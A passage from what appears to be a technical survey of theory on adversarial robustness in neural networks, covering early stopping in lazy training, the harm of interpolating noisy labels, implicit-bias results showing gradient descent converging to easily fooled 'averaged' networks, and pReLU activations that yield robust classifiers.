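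The proof splits the adversarial risk into the ordinary error and how much the output changes within radius $r$. The mean square of this change is at most a constant times $r^2$ times the squared Sobolev norm, which measures the size of the function and its derivatives (in one dimension with $s<1$, the factor is $r^{2s}$). Early stopping keeps that norm bounded as $n$ grows. The stopping time doesn't depend on $r$, so it can be chosen without knowing the strength of the attack.

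This guarantee has two practical limits. The stopping time depends on $s$, which is usually unknown. The theorem also applies to real networks only through a bound on their distance from the idealized kernel solution. This bound shrinks as $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$, so with the constants set to 1, the width $m$ would have to exceed $10^{35}$ to bring it down to 0.01.

Networks can also learn signal before noise outside lazy training. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, found that networks can learn useful features early and overfit much later, although they studied only ordinary test error.

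### What does fitting the noise cost?

Now let training continue until the network passes through every label. Hou and colleagues proved that if the noise is Gaussian, the target is bounded and $nr^d$ tends to infinity, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times

$$\log(nr^d).$$

The ball of radius $r$ around a test point contains on the order of $nr^d$ training inputs. The network reproduces the label at each of them, including the noise, so the attacker moves the test input to the one whose noise is largest in magnitude. Among $N$ Gaussian noise values, the largest square is roughly $2\sigma^2\ln N$, so the damage grows with the logarithm of the number of training inputs in the ball.

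With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over the unit square, a ball of radius 0.1 contains about 314 of them. The approximation $2\ln 314$ puts the largest squared noise among these at 11.5 times the variance, which is somewhat high for so few points. The expected value is closer to 9.8 times the variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the attacker can therefore move the output by more than 0.9, even if the target is flat.

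The next table uses the same inputs, with $\sigma=1$ and a target that is zero everywhere. The third column is the lowest adversarial risk that any interpolating function can have. The last column is the optimal rate without interpolation for $s=1.5$, up to constants.

| Radius | Average number of training inputs within reach | Lowest risk with interpolation | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
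| 0.01 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 314 | 9.8 | 0.014 |

At a radius of 0.001, only about 3 percent of test points are close enough to a point with a noisy label to be affected, so the average damage is small. The damage becomes serious near a radius of 0.01, the typical spacing between inputs.

This argument does not depend on the tangent kernel. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) proved matching upper and lower bounds for every method that interpolates, whatever its architecture. They also covered methods that fit each label only to within a distance $\delta$, where the attacker gains the amount by which the noise exceeds $\delta$. In the example with 314 labels, fitting every label to within one standard deviation still leaves a risk of about $4.5\,\sigma^2$. The extra risk disappears only when $\delta$ is large enough to cover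 the largest noise values, which grow as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

Peng and Yang call one consequence the curse of sample size. With a fixed radius, more data puts more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. At $r=0.1$, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million examples raises the lowest possible risk from 9.8 to about 18 times the noise variance, while a method that smooths over the noise would improve or stay the same.

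Hou and colleagues proved that the logarithmic bound holds once a lazy network has trained for time $n^{6/d+1}$, which is $10^{16}$ in the example, compared with 250 for early stopping. They obtained this time from the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs. By then the network has fitted even the last direction, but harm can begin far earlier. By the eigenvalue estimate above, the network has fitted most of the noise by a time of about $n^{(d+1)/d}$, or $10^6$.

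### Do experiments show the same pattern?

Hou and colleagues calculated the exact kernel solution over time for three datasets. Two were artificial, with inputs in one and five dimensions, a sine-shaped target and noise of standard deviation 0.3. The third was a medical dataset in which ten measurements, such as age and blood pressure, predict the progression of diabetes. They measured the adversarial risk at radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. For all three datasets, the risk fell and then rose. The rise was drastic for the one-dimensional dataset, but the risk levelled off for the other two.

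Only the one-dimensional case tests the logarithmic theorem. With 400 examples and a radius of 0.05, the attacker can reach about 40 labels in one dimension, but in five dimensions only about one test point in 1,500 has any label within reach. The rise in five dimensions must therefore come from how the fitted function behaves between the training inputs, including its ordinary error.

They also trained a real ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on ten one-dimensional examples. Its adversarial loss was again U-shaped. At the best stopping time, the learned function was smooth and close to the target, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy training points. Because it used only ten examples, the experiment illustrates the effect more than it tests it.

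One possible defence is to smooth the finished network. Hou and colleagues evaluated the kernel solution at many randomly shifted copies of each test input, with shifts of standard deviation 0.1 per coordinate, and used a trimming filter to limit the influence of extreme outputs. This kept the risk stable in one dimension even after a million training steps, but it performed poorly in five dimensions and on the diabetes data. This is probably because shifts of this size cover dozens of training inputs in one dimension, so the noise in their labels averages out, whereas in five dimensions a ball with the radius of a typical shift contains only about one of 400 training inputs.

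Peng and Yang tested the curse of sample size with one-dimensional inputs spread over an interval of length 4 and noise of variance 0.5. They compared local polynomial regression, which smooths over the noise, with a version that gives infinite weight to a label at its own input and so passes through every label. For one target and a radius of 0.1, the medians over 100 repetitions were:

| Number of examples | Adversarial risk, smoothing | Adversarial risk, interpolating |
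|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| 300 | 0.12 | 2.25 |

The measured risks of the interpolating method are close to those expected if the attacker exploits the worst label within reach. With 80 examples, the attacker can reach 4 labels on average, and the expected largest squared noise among them is 1.17. With 300 examples, the attacker can reach 15 labels on average, and the expected largest squared noise is 2.20.

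Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units to predict cars' fuel consumption, using 300 of the 392 cars in the dataset for training. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the ordinary error rose by 14 percent, from 0.595 at epoch 30 to 0.681 at epoch 1,000. Over the same period, the adversarial error for shifts of up to 0.1 per input rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The median adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20, while the ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30. This network may not have been lazy, so the result supports the argument about interpolation but not the theorem about tangent kernels.

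### Why doesn't low ordinary error help?

With a ReLU network's tangent kernel, fitting noise is harmful even without an attack. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller et al., 2023) proved that in a fixed dimension, the ordinary error does not go to zero if the kernel solution fits a constant share of the noise. This raises the question of whether a kernel that can interpolate noisy data without harming the ordinary error would also remove the adversarial problem.

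Haas and colleagues designed such kernels by adding a very narrow spike to a smooth kernel. The spike lets the function jump to each noisy label and return at once, so the smooth part doesn't have to fit the noise. For networks, they got a similar effect by adding tiny, rapid oscillations to the ReLU activation. Their trained networks fitted every label in small, low-dimensional datasets and still predicted well.

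Hou and colleagues analysed a kernel of this kind with spikes of width $n^{-3/d}$. With 10,000 inputs in the unit square, the spikes are about $10^{-6}$ wide and together cover about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of the area. A random test point almost never lands on a spike, so the fitted noise barely affects ordinary error. But an attacker who can move the point by up to 0.1 can reach about 314 spikes. Hou and colleagues proved that the adversarial risk again grows at least as fast as $\log(nr^d)$.

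The height of the spikes needs a correction, though it doesn't affect this bound. On the training inputs, a narrow spike adds a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as a ridge penalty does. With the printed height of $n^{-1/5}$, this constant is larger than the typical smallest eigenvalues of the smooth kernel, of order $n^{-1/d}$, only if $d<5$. In five or more dimensions, the smooth part still fits a constant share of the noise, and by the theorem of Haas and colleagues the ordinary error does not go to zero. Higher spikes would fix this by making the constant larger.

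### Interpolation in high-dimensional linear models

In high dimensions, there may be no training input near the test point, but fitted noise can still make a model fragile. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves this for linear regression. "Benign overfitting" means a model fits noisy labels exactly and its ordinary error still goes to zero as $n$ grows. In the paper's setting, the adversarial risk of the smallest weight vector that fits the data still diverges at any fixed perturbation radius, unless the noise is very small.

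For a linear model with weight vector $\hat\theta$, the adversarial risk is at least the ordinary error plus $r^2\|\hat\theta\|^2$, so a long weight vector is enough to make the model fragile. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have one direction of variance 1, which carries the signal, and 100,000 weak directions of variance $10^{-5}$ each. The weak parts of the training inputs each have length about 1 and are nearly orthogonal to one another. The model can therefore fit the noise $\xi_i$ in one label by adding about $\xi_i$ times that input's weak part to the weights, which hardly changes its predictions on the other examples.

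Doing this for all 1,000 examples adds about $1{,}000\,\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector. A new input varies so little in the weak directions that the added weights increase the ordinary error by only $10^{-5}\times1{,}000\,\sigma^2=0.01\,\sigma^2$. But an attacker can move the input in the direction of the added weights, so a perturbation of length 0.1, about 7 percent of the input's length, changes the output by $3.2\,\sigma$ and adds about $10\,\sigma^2$ to the risk.

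Hao and Zhang also proved that a ridge penalty can't always resolve this conflict. If the variances and the target's weights both decline slowly from one direction to the next, no single penalty makes both the ordinary and adversarial risks small. They extended their results to tangent kernels, but Hou and colleagues object that the extension's assumptions about the target effectively reduce the kernel to a linear model.

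Hao and Zhang remark that if the labels contain no noise, the interpolating weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it can't be longer. They conclude that it is always robust. An earlier paper by Donhauser and colleagues, *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Peng and Yang's summary, the paper showed that the interpolating solution has a higher adversarial risk than regularized ones.

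Both statements can be true, because a model can be no more sensitive than the target and still have more adversarial risk than necessary. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, there are half as many examples as dimensions, and the target is linear and noiseless with variance 1. The interpolating solution recovers half the squared length of the true weight vector, which leaves an ordinary error of 0.5. At radius 0.5, its adversarial risk is 1.02, slightly worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero. Halving all its weights raises the ordinary error to 0.625 but lowers the adversarial risk to 0.88. Shrinking the weights slightly always helps here, because it reduces the gradient proportionally while barely changing the ordinary error.

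For classification, by contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal ordinary and adversarial risk under moderate perturbations. Their data come from two clusters, and Hao and Zhang describe the result as one for low noise. Interpolation can therefore be compatible with robustness, but it does harm when an attacker can exploit the fitted noise with a small perturbation, either because noisy examples lie nearby or because the noise has made the weight vector long.

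### How can a lazy network be robust if no lazy network is robust?

The early-stopping guarantee is consistent with the theorem of Wang and colleagues that a single gradient step fools every network close enough to its initialization, because the two results describe different limits. Wang and colleagues let the input dimension $d$ grow, and the perturbation they need is of order $1/\sqrt d$ for inputs of length 1. In two dimensions this is 71 percent of the input's length even without the constants, so their theorem doesn't rule out a robust network there.

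The guarantee of Hou and colleagues is equally uninformative in high dimensions. It requires $s>d/2$, so for MNIST images with 784 pixels, the target would need more than 392 derivatives, and the hidden constants depend on $d$ in a way that isn't specified. Their lower bound for interpolation is also uninformative, because at $r=0.1$ in 784 dimensions, $nr^d$ exceeds 1 only with more than $10^{784}$ examples. Noisy labels inside the perturbation ball therefore can't be the main reason image classifiers are easy to fool.

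The other major difference is the initial function. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the mirrored networks that Hou and colleagues use. Without mirroring, Hou and colleagues' guarantee would be weaker, because the network would in effect have to learn $f_\star-f_0$, where $f_0$ is the random initial function. Chen, Li and Lin's result on random initialization implies that this difference has a smoothness of only about $3/2$, even if $f_\star$ is very smooth. This meets the condition $s>d/2$ in one and two dimensions, so the proof still works there, but with a slower rate. In three or more dimensions, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

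Although regression and classification measure success differently, a small adversarial risk in regression also limits class flips if the target is always $+1$ or $-1$. Any flip then involves a squared error of at least 1, so the share of inputs that an attacker can flip is at most the adversarial risk. A risk of 0.014 would limit flips to 1.4 percent of inputs. If the target is often near zero, a small adversarial risk still allows many flips, because moving an output from 0.05 to $-0.05$ changes its class but barely affects the squared error.

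The two theorems allow weight changes of the same order, so the size of the changes does not explain the contradiction either. In the linear approximation, the total distance the weights move equals the kernel norm of the function they learn. Early stopping keeps this norm bounded as $n$ grows if the target belongs to the kernel's function space. The movement is spread over $m$ hidden units, so the movement per unit is of order $1/\sqrt m$, as Wang and colleagues allow. A lazy network can therefore be robust in a low, fixed dimension if it starts from the zero function and stops training before it fits the noise.

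## Why does feature learning often end in a network that is easy to fool?

In the quadratic regression model, full training with enough hidden units recovered the target exactly, including its sensitivity. Classification constrains the network less, because the labels fix only the sign of the output at the training examples, and functions with very different flip distances can agree on those signs. The implicit bias of the training method determines which of these functions the network learns. For two-layer ReLU networks with the usual classification losses, theorists have proved that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data.

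### What happens once every example is on the correct side?

Let $q=y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss $e^{-q}$ and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-q})$ stay above zero at every finite $q$, so gradient flow can always reduce them further by making the outputs larger. The outputs grow slowly. For example, a single output that starts at zero and follows $dq/dt=e^{-q}$ reaches $q=\ln(1+t)$, which is 13.8 at $t=10^6$ and 27.6 at $t=10^{12}$.

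The networks in this section have a bias in each hidden unit:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m z_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j).$$

Theorists call such a network homogeneous because scaling all the weights and biases by a common factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor (here the square). Let $\theta$ be the vector of all weights and biases. The robustness of a homogeneous classifier depends only on the direction of $\theta$, so we need to know which direction $\theta$ takes as it grows.

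The examples with the smallest $q$ dominate the gradient. Under the exponential loss, an example at $q=10$ counts about 22,000 times as much as one at $q=20$. Training therefore turns $\theta$ towards directions that raise the lowest outputs. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved where this leads. Once the total loss falls below the loss of a single example with output zero (1 for the exponential loss, 0.69 for the logistic), the length of $\theta$ grows without limit, and its direction converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

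$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every } i.$$

Solving this problem means finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. This is equivalent to fixing the length of the weights and maximizing the lowest such output, called the margin in parameter space. The stationary points are the points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. A KKT point need not even be a local minimum.

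For a hidden unit, the conditions imply that

$$w_j=z_j\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates the unit and 0 if it doesn't (or any value in between if the hidden sum is exactly zero). The multipliers $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and they are zero for examples with an output above 1. In the limit, every hidden weight vector is therefore a combination of training inputs. Whatever remains of the random initial weights becomes negligible next to the growing rest, though only at the logarithmic pace above.

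### Why a large margin doesn't mean a large distance

For a linear classifier through the origin whose weight vector has length 1, the output is the distance to the decision boundary, so maximizing the margin also maximizes robustness. This equivalence fails for networks with a hidden layer.

Take $k=100$ orthogonal cluster centers $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ of length $\sqrt d=100$ in $d=10{,}000$ dimensions, with 50 centers in each class. Here are three networks that all output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at every center, with the correct sign:

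- **Thresholded:** one hidden unit per center, with weights $2\mu_j/d$ and bias $-1$.
- **Unthresholded:** one hidden unit per center, with weights $\mu_j/d$ and no bias.
- **Averaged:** one hidden unit per class, whose weights are the sum of $\mu_j/d$ over the class, and no bias.

We can compare them by half the squared length of $\theta$, which the margin problem minimizes. Multiplying a unit's hidden weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the function, so the table uses the scaling that makes this quantity smallest.

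| Network | Half the squared weight length | Smallest change that flips the class of a center |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 100 | 71 |
| Unthresholded | 1 | 14 |
| Averaged | 0.14 | 10 |

The network with the smallest weights, and so the largest margin, is the easiest to fool. Averaging keeps the weights small because the centers are orthogonal. A unit that covers 50 centers needs a weight vector only $\sqrt{50}\approx7$ times as long as a unit that covers one, whereas 50 separate units have 50 times the total weight size. Thresholds add much more to the total because a bias of 1 counts as much as a weight vector of length 1, and the weight vectors here are far shorter. Even if biases were not counted, the thresholded network would have a total weight size of 2, still 14 times that of the averaged one.

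The averaged network is fragile because it responds to all 100 centers. A perturbation can lower the input's components along all 50 centers of its own class and raise those along the 50 centers of the other class. The output falls at a rate of $\sqrt{k/d}=0.1$ per unit length, so it drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of $\sqrt{d/k}=10$. In the thresholded network, a unit for another center stays off until the input has moved 50 towards that center. The predicted class changes only halfway between two centers of opposite classes, at a distance of $\sqrt{d/2}\approx71$. No classifier can guarantee more than that at both centers, since they are 141 apart.

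Standard Gaussian noise again does little harm. It is ten times as long as the averaged network's flip distance but changes the network's output by only about 0.1, so the network still almost always classifies noisy examples correctly.

### Nearly orthogonal training points

The table compares three hand-made networks, and training may stop at a KKT point that doesn't have the smallest possible weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved a result that covers every KKT point, whatever the width or the initialization. The training inputs have length $\sqrt d$, and $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. The theorem requires

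$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

and a share of at least $c$ of the examples in each class. A single vector proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$, with length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}$, then fools the network at every training example. Subtracting it from a positive example takes the output from 1 to $-1$ or lower, and adding it to a negative example does the reverse. A thresholded network with one unit per example fits the same labels and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

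The proof uses the formula for $w_j$ and the near-orthogonality of the inputs to show that the inner product of $w_j$ with $\sum_i y_ix_i$ has the same sign as the output weight $z_j$. Moving a positive example against this sum therefore lowers the hidden sum of every unit with a positive output weight and raises that of every unit with a negative one. Some units with negative output weights may be inactive, so raising their hidden sums might have no effect at first. The KKT conditions limit how far below zero these sums can be, so a short first part of the step brings them all to zero, and the rest of the step lowers the output. Since the direction depends only on the training data, the same perturbation works on every network that training could converge to. Similarly, perturbations made for one real network often fool another.

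For 3,333 orthogonal examples in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, the constants in the proof give an adversarial perturbation of length about 8.7, while the thresholded network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. The guarantee is much weaker for random inputs. Their inner products are typically around 100 in 10,000 dimensions, so the condition allows only about a dozen examples. With twelve examples, the guaranteed length is around 200, which is more than the distance between two inputs, so the theorem is uninformative. It becomes informative for random data only in much higher dimensions, because the perturbation's length grows roughly as $d^{1/4}$ while the inputs' length grows as $d^{1/2}$.

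The effect also appeared in experiments well beyond these limits. Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on random inputs with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions and with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 31,600 in the largest case. After training, the outputs for at least 92 percent of the examples were within 10 percent of the lowest output. Moving these examples along one shared direction, by a distance much shorter than $\sqrt d$, flipped the classification of all of them. With $n=d$, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

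However, the experiments used an increasing learning rate and ended only when the loss was below $10^{-30}$. At a fixed learning rate, reaching that loss would take a time of about $10^{30}$, because the outputs grow logarithmically. The proof that a robust network exists also needs one hidden unit per example, and the largest datasets had far more examples than the network had hidden units. For those datasets, the experiments show that the trained networks were fragile, but not that a robust network of the same width existed.

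### Clustered data and new examples

That theorem covers only perturbations of training examples, and its main version requires fewer examples than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the clusters, rather than individual examples, are nearly orthogonal. The data have $k$ clusters, with centers of length $\sqrt d$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each coordinate. All examples in a cluster share a label.

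With at least $k\ln^2d$ training examples (about 85 per cluster in 10,000 dimensions), every KKT point provably classifies new examples correctly with high probability, however many hidden units the network has. But a single fixed perturbation flips the prediction on almost all new examples. It points along the signed sum of the cluster centers and has length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, where $c$ is the smaller class's share of the clusters. A thresholded network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

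The network is accurate and easy to fool for the same reason. Units with positive output weights collectively have a substantial component along every positive cluster, so the network recognizes new examples from all of them. These components also give an attacker $k$ directions to combine in a perturbation.

An accurate classifier for the same data can be hard to fool. A nearest-neighbor rule copies the label of the closest training example. If the noise is small enough that each cluster has a radius of order 1, this rule is also accurate on new examples, and Frei and colleagues point out that flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$.

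The assumptions are again hard to meet at ordinary problem sizes. With $\sigma=1$ and exactly orthogonal centers, the theorem's condition on the clusters requires about 1.4 million dimensions even for two clusters. With $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, it allows up to 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions.

### How gradient descent comes to average features

A KKT analysis describes only the end of training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent step by step on similar data with exactly orthogonal centers and noise of standard deviation 1. They fixed the output weights, half positive and half negative, and trained the hidden weights and biases from very small random values.

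At first, all outputs are close to zero, so every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient. A unit with a positive output weight moves towards the positive examples that activate it, which include some from almost every cluster because of the noise. Even if a unit's initial weights point away from a cluster center by two standard deviations, about 2 percent of that cluster's examples still activate it. These examples pull the unit towards the center of the whole cluster. After the first update, every positive example activates every unit with a positive output weight.

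From then on, all positive units receive the same updates from the positive examples. If one cluster falls behind, its examples have a higher loss and a larger influence on the gradient, so the cluster catches up. The coefficients of the different centers therefore stay nearly equal as they grow. The binary labels give training no reason to separate two clusters of the same class, and each unit ends up with the sum of all its class's centers. After $T$ steps, the positive hidden weight vectors are all close to

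$$\lambda^{(T)}\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{d},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda^{(T)}$ grows logarithmically. Apart from the overall scale, this is the averaged network in the table above. The theorem confirms, for this setting, a conjecture that Min and Vidal made in 2024.

The result holds after a finite number of steps, so it doesn't depend on slow convergence to a KKT point. It implies nearly perfect accuracy on unperturbed examples and nearly zero accuracy under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. With balanced classes, the perturbation in the proof has length $4\sqrt{d/k}$. In the worked example this is 40, which is four times the flip distance at a center. But the theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$ and $n$ at least of order $k^7$. With the constants set to 1, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million examples.

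### Do trained networks average?

Li and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and only 1,000 examples. The network had 10 hidden units, five for each class, and trained for 100 steps. Each positive unit ended with nearly equal cosines to the five positive centers and smaller cosines to the negative ones. Perfect averaging would give a cosine of 0.45 to each of the five positive centers, while a specialized unit would have a cosine of 1 to one center and 0 to the others. The update rule implies that the outputs had reached only about 1.7 after 100 steps, so averaging can occur long before the limit that the KKT theorems describe.

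The effect persisted with 50,000 examples instead of 1,000, but it depended on small initial weights and a small learning rate, which the theorem also assumes. Li and colleagues also tested centers that were not exactly orthogonal, but only up to a cosine of 0.009. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so this test hardly departs from the assumption of orthogonality.

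They then divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and trained a small two-layer network on the features of a pre-trained image network, using the average feature vector of each class as its cluster center. The same pattern appeared, both in this test and in a second one with features from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. This evidence is less direct because Li and colleagues averaged the weights within groups of 3 or 100 units before measuring the cosines. The two-class networks had 30 hidden units in the first test and 1,000 in the second. After that averaging, a group of units that each specialized in a different class could also look averaged.

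In a direct test of robustness, deeper networks trained from scratch on MNIST (odd against even digits) and on the two-group version of CIFAR-10 resisted attacks better when trained with all ten class labels than with two. We would expect this if two labels encourage averaging, but ten labels also give the network more information, which could help in other ways.

### How much fragility can averaging explain?

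In the example with orthogonal centers, averaging reduces the flip distance from $\sqrt{d/2}$ to $\sqrt{d/k}$, a factor of $\sqrt{k/2}$. This factor is 7 with 100 clusters but only 2.2 with 10. The averaged network's flip distance is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the length of an input at a cluster center, so reducing it to one percent of that length takes 10,000 clusters. Averaging over ten image classes therefore can't explain perturbations that people don't notice. If averaging is a main cause of these perturbations, networks must be combining much finer features, such as the many local patterns that distinguish one class from another.

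Li and colleagues conjecture that this mixing of features also happens in more complicated, nonlinear forms. They cite Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), who found that individual units in CLIP can encode several unrelated concepts and used these combinations to generate misleading images. In one example, a picture of a cat with elephants and a sign led CLIP to favor the label "dog". This shows that units in a real network mix features, but it doesn't show that mixing causes most of the network's vulnerability to small perturbations.

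Near-orthogonality is also more plausible for learned features than for raw pixels. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's representations of CIFAR-10 images roughly form separate clusters by class. But an attacker changes pixels, and a calculation in feature space leaves out how far a small change in pixels moves the features, which depends on the earlier layers.

The theorem on convergence to a KKT point covers homogeneous ReLU networks of any depth, but the three fragility theorems use the explicit form of a two-layer network. Vardi and colleagues listed deeper networks and other optimizers as open questions.

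*Flavors of Margin* (2024) later extended the margin analysis to other optimizers, covering steepest descent methods on any homogeneous network. One of these is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to set the direction. Each method measures the size of the weights differently, so each maximizes a different margin.

The bias of Adam, the most widely used optimizer, depends on its settings. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Bohan Wang and colleagues (2021) found the same bias as for gradient descent. Their analysis covers a regime in which a small constant that stabilizes Adam's steps eventually dominates them. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved a different bias, towards a margin that depends on the largest single weight, for smooth homogeneous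 networks and a learning rate that decays fast enough. The ReLU isn't smooth, so that result doesn't directly cover the networks in this section.

Defining the margin differently need not produce a more robust network. Suppose we measure the size of $\theta$ by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length. In the worked example, if the averaged and unthresholded networks have the same number of hidden units, the averaged network still has the larger margin, because each of its units contributes to the output at all 50 centers of its class instead of at only one.

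## When does feature learning end in a robust network?

Averaging makes a network fragile only if a class contains several clusters. With one cluster per class, ordinary training of a ReLU network can place the decision boundary as far from the data as possible. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with two hidden units and two training examples, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line. Once the network classifies both examples correctly, gradient descent converges to the boundary at 0, midway between them.

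They call the convergence prohibitively slow, because the remaining distance shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. The boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant that depends on how unequal the initial weights were, and whose denominator grows with the logarithm of the training time. In about 10 percent of successful runs, the constant is at least 1. If it is 1, the boundary is still about 0.07 from its best position after a training time of $10^6$, and getting within 0.01 takes a training time of about $10^{43}$. This hardly matters for robustness, since the flip distance is already 0.93 out of a possible 1.

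When each class has several clusters, plain ReLU training moves toward the averaged network, which is a bigger problem than slow convergence. Two methods have been proven to prevent this without training on perturbed inputs: changing the activation and changing the labels.

### An activation that favors the closest cluster

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, used the cluster model of the previous section with exactly orthogonal centers, but scaled the centers to length 1. The noise around each center has a total length of about $\alpha$. They replaced the ReLU by a polynomial version, pReLU:

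$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m z_j\,\frac{\sigma(w_j^\top x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$, this is the ordinary ReLU network. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies each unit's ReLU response by $\cos^{p-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the unit's weights. When $\cos\theta = 0.1$ and $p=3$, the response is 1 percent of the ReLU's.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and one unit aligned with each center. With $p=1$ this is the unthresholded network from the earlier comparison, which an attacker can fool at a center by spreading a perturbation of 14 percent of the center's length over all 50 opposing clusters. A perturbation of length 0.1 spread this way raises each opposing component by 0.014. Together, the opposing units then contribute 0.71 if $p=1$, but only 0.00014 if $p=3$.

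In general, suppose the attacker lowers the input's component along its own center from 1 to $1-a$ and raises the opposing components to $b_1,b_2,\dots$. The class flips when

$$(1-a)^p\le\sum_l b_l^p.$$

For $p\ge2$, the $p$th root of the right side is at most the Euclidean length $\|b\|$. The attacker therefore needs $a+\|b\|\ge1$, and the shortest such perturbation has length $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. Spreading the perturbation over many clusters no longer helps the attacker. Min and Vidal proved that nearly the same radius holds for new, noisy examples if $d/\alpha^2$ is much larger than $k^2\log k$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. The averaged function fails at a radius of about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.1 in this example.

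*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that no classifier on this data can be robust to perturbations larger than 0.71. This is the earlier limit of half the distance between two centers, which also holds for noisy inputs because two inputs with the same noise are exactly as far apart as their centers. The most accurate classifier for unperturbed data, which in effect picks the nearest cluster, comes close to this limit.

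### How small initial weights let units specialize

While all the weights are still small, training mainly turns the units' weight vectors. Consider a unit with a positive output weight, trained on the cluster centers themselves. If its cosines with two positive centers are $c_1>c_2>0$, the early dynamics that Min and Vidal derived imply

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{c_1}{c_2}=p\,\big(c_1^{\,p-2}-c_2^{\,p-2}\big).$$

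For $p=1$ the right side is negative, so the ratio of the larger cosine to the smaller falls towards 1 and the unit turns towards the average. For $p=2$ the ratio stays constant, and for $p>2$ it grows. With $p=3$ and initial cosines of 0.03 and 0.02, the second is still about 0.05 when the first reaches 0.5.

The weight vectors hardly grow during this phase. With $p=3$, if a unit's hidden and output weights start at equal size and one cluster dominates, the length of its weight vector has not quite doubled when the cosine reaches 0.99. A network with initial weights of around $10^{-7}$ therefore still has negligible outputs when the directions have settled. The units then keep their directions and grow until the outputs fit the labels. If the initial weights are large, the network can fit the labels before its units have turned.

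The 2024 paper's theorem on training covers only the early phase, with the exact centers as training data. With $p=1$, a positive unit that is already close to the average direction stays there. With $p\ge3$, a unit that starts outside a narrow cone around the average never enters it. The paper conjectured but did not prove that full training ends near the averaged function for $p=1$ and near the function with separate features for $p\ge3$. Li and colleagues then proved the $p=1$ case for networks with fixed output weights.

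Min and Vidal (2025) proved the second half for every $p>2$. The trained network comes within order $\alpha^2$ of the separate-feature function and withstands perturbations up to 0.71 minus a term of order $\alpha^{2/p}$. They describe this as a full proof of their conjecture, but the theorem uses squared loss, while the conjecture concerned the exponential and logistic losses. The theorem also assumes that every unit starts clearly closer to one center than to the others, or clearly away from all of them. Random weights don't satisfy this in high dimensions, because their cosines with the centers are only about $1/\sqrt d$.

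The other conditions are also strict. The initial weights must be of order $\alpha^{8k}$, which is $10^{-80}$ for ten clusters and $\alpha=0.1$. With the hidden constants set to 1 and $p=3$, guaranteeing a radius of 0.5 requires the noise to be at most about 1.2 percent of a center's length. Li and colleagues' theorem on averaging allows noise as long as the center.

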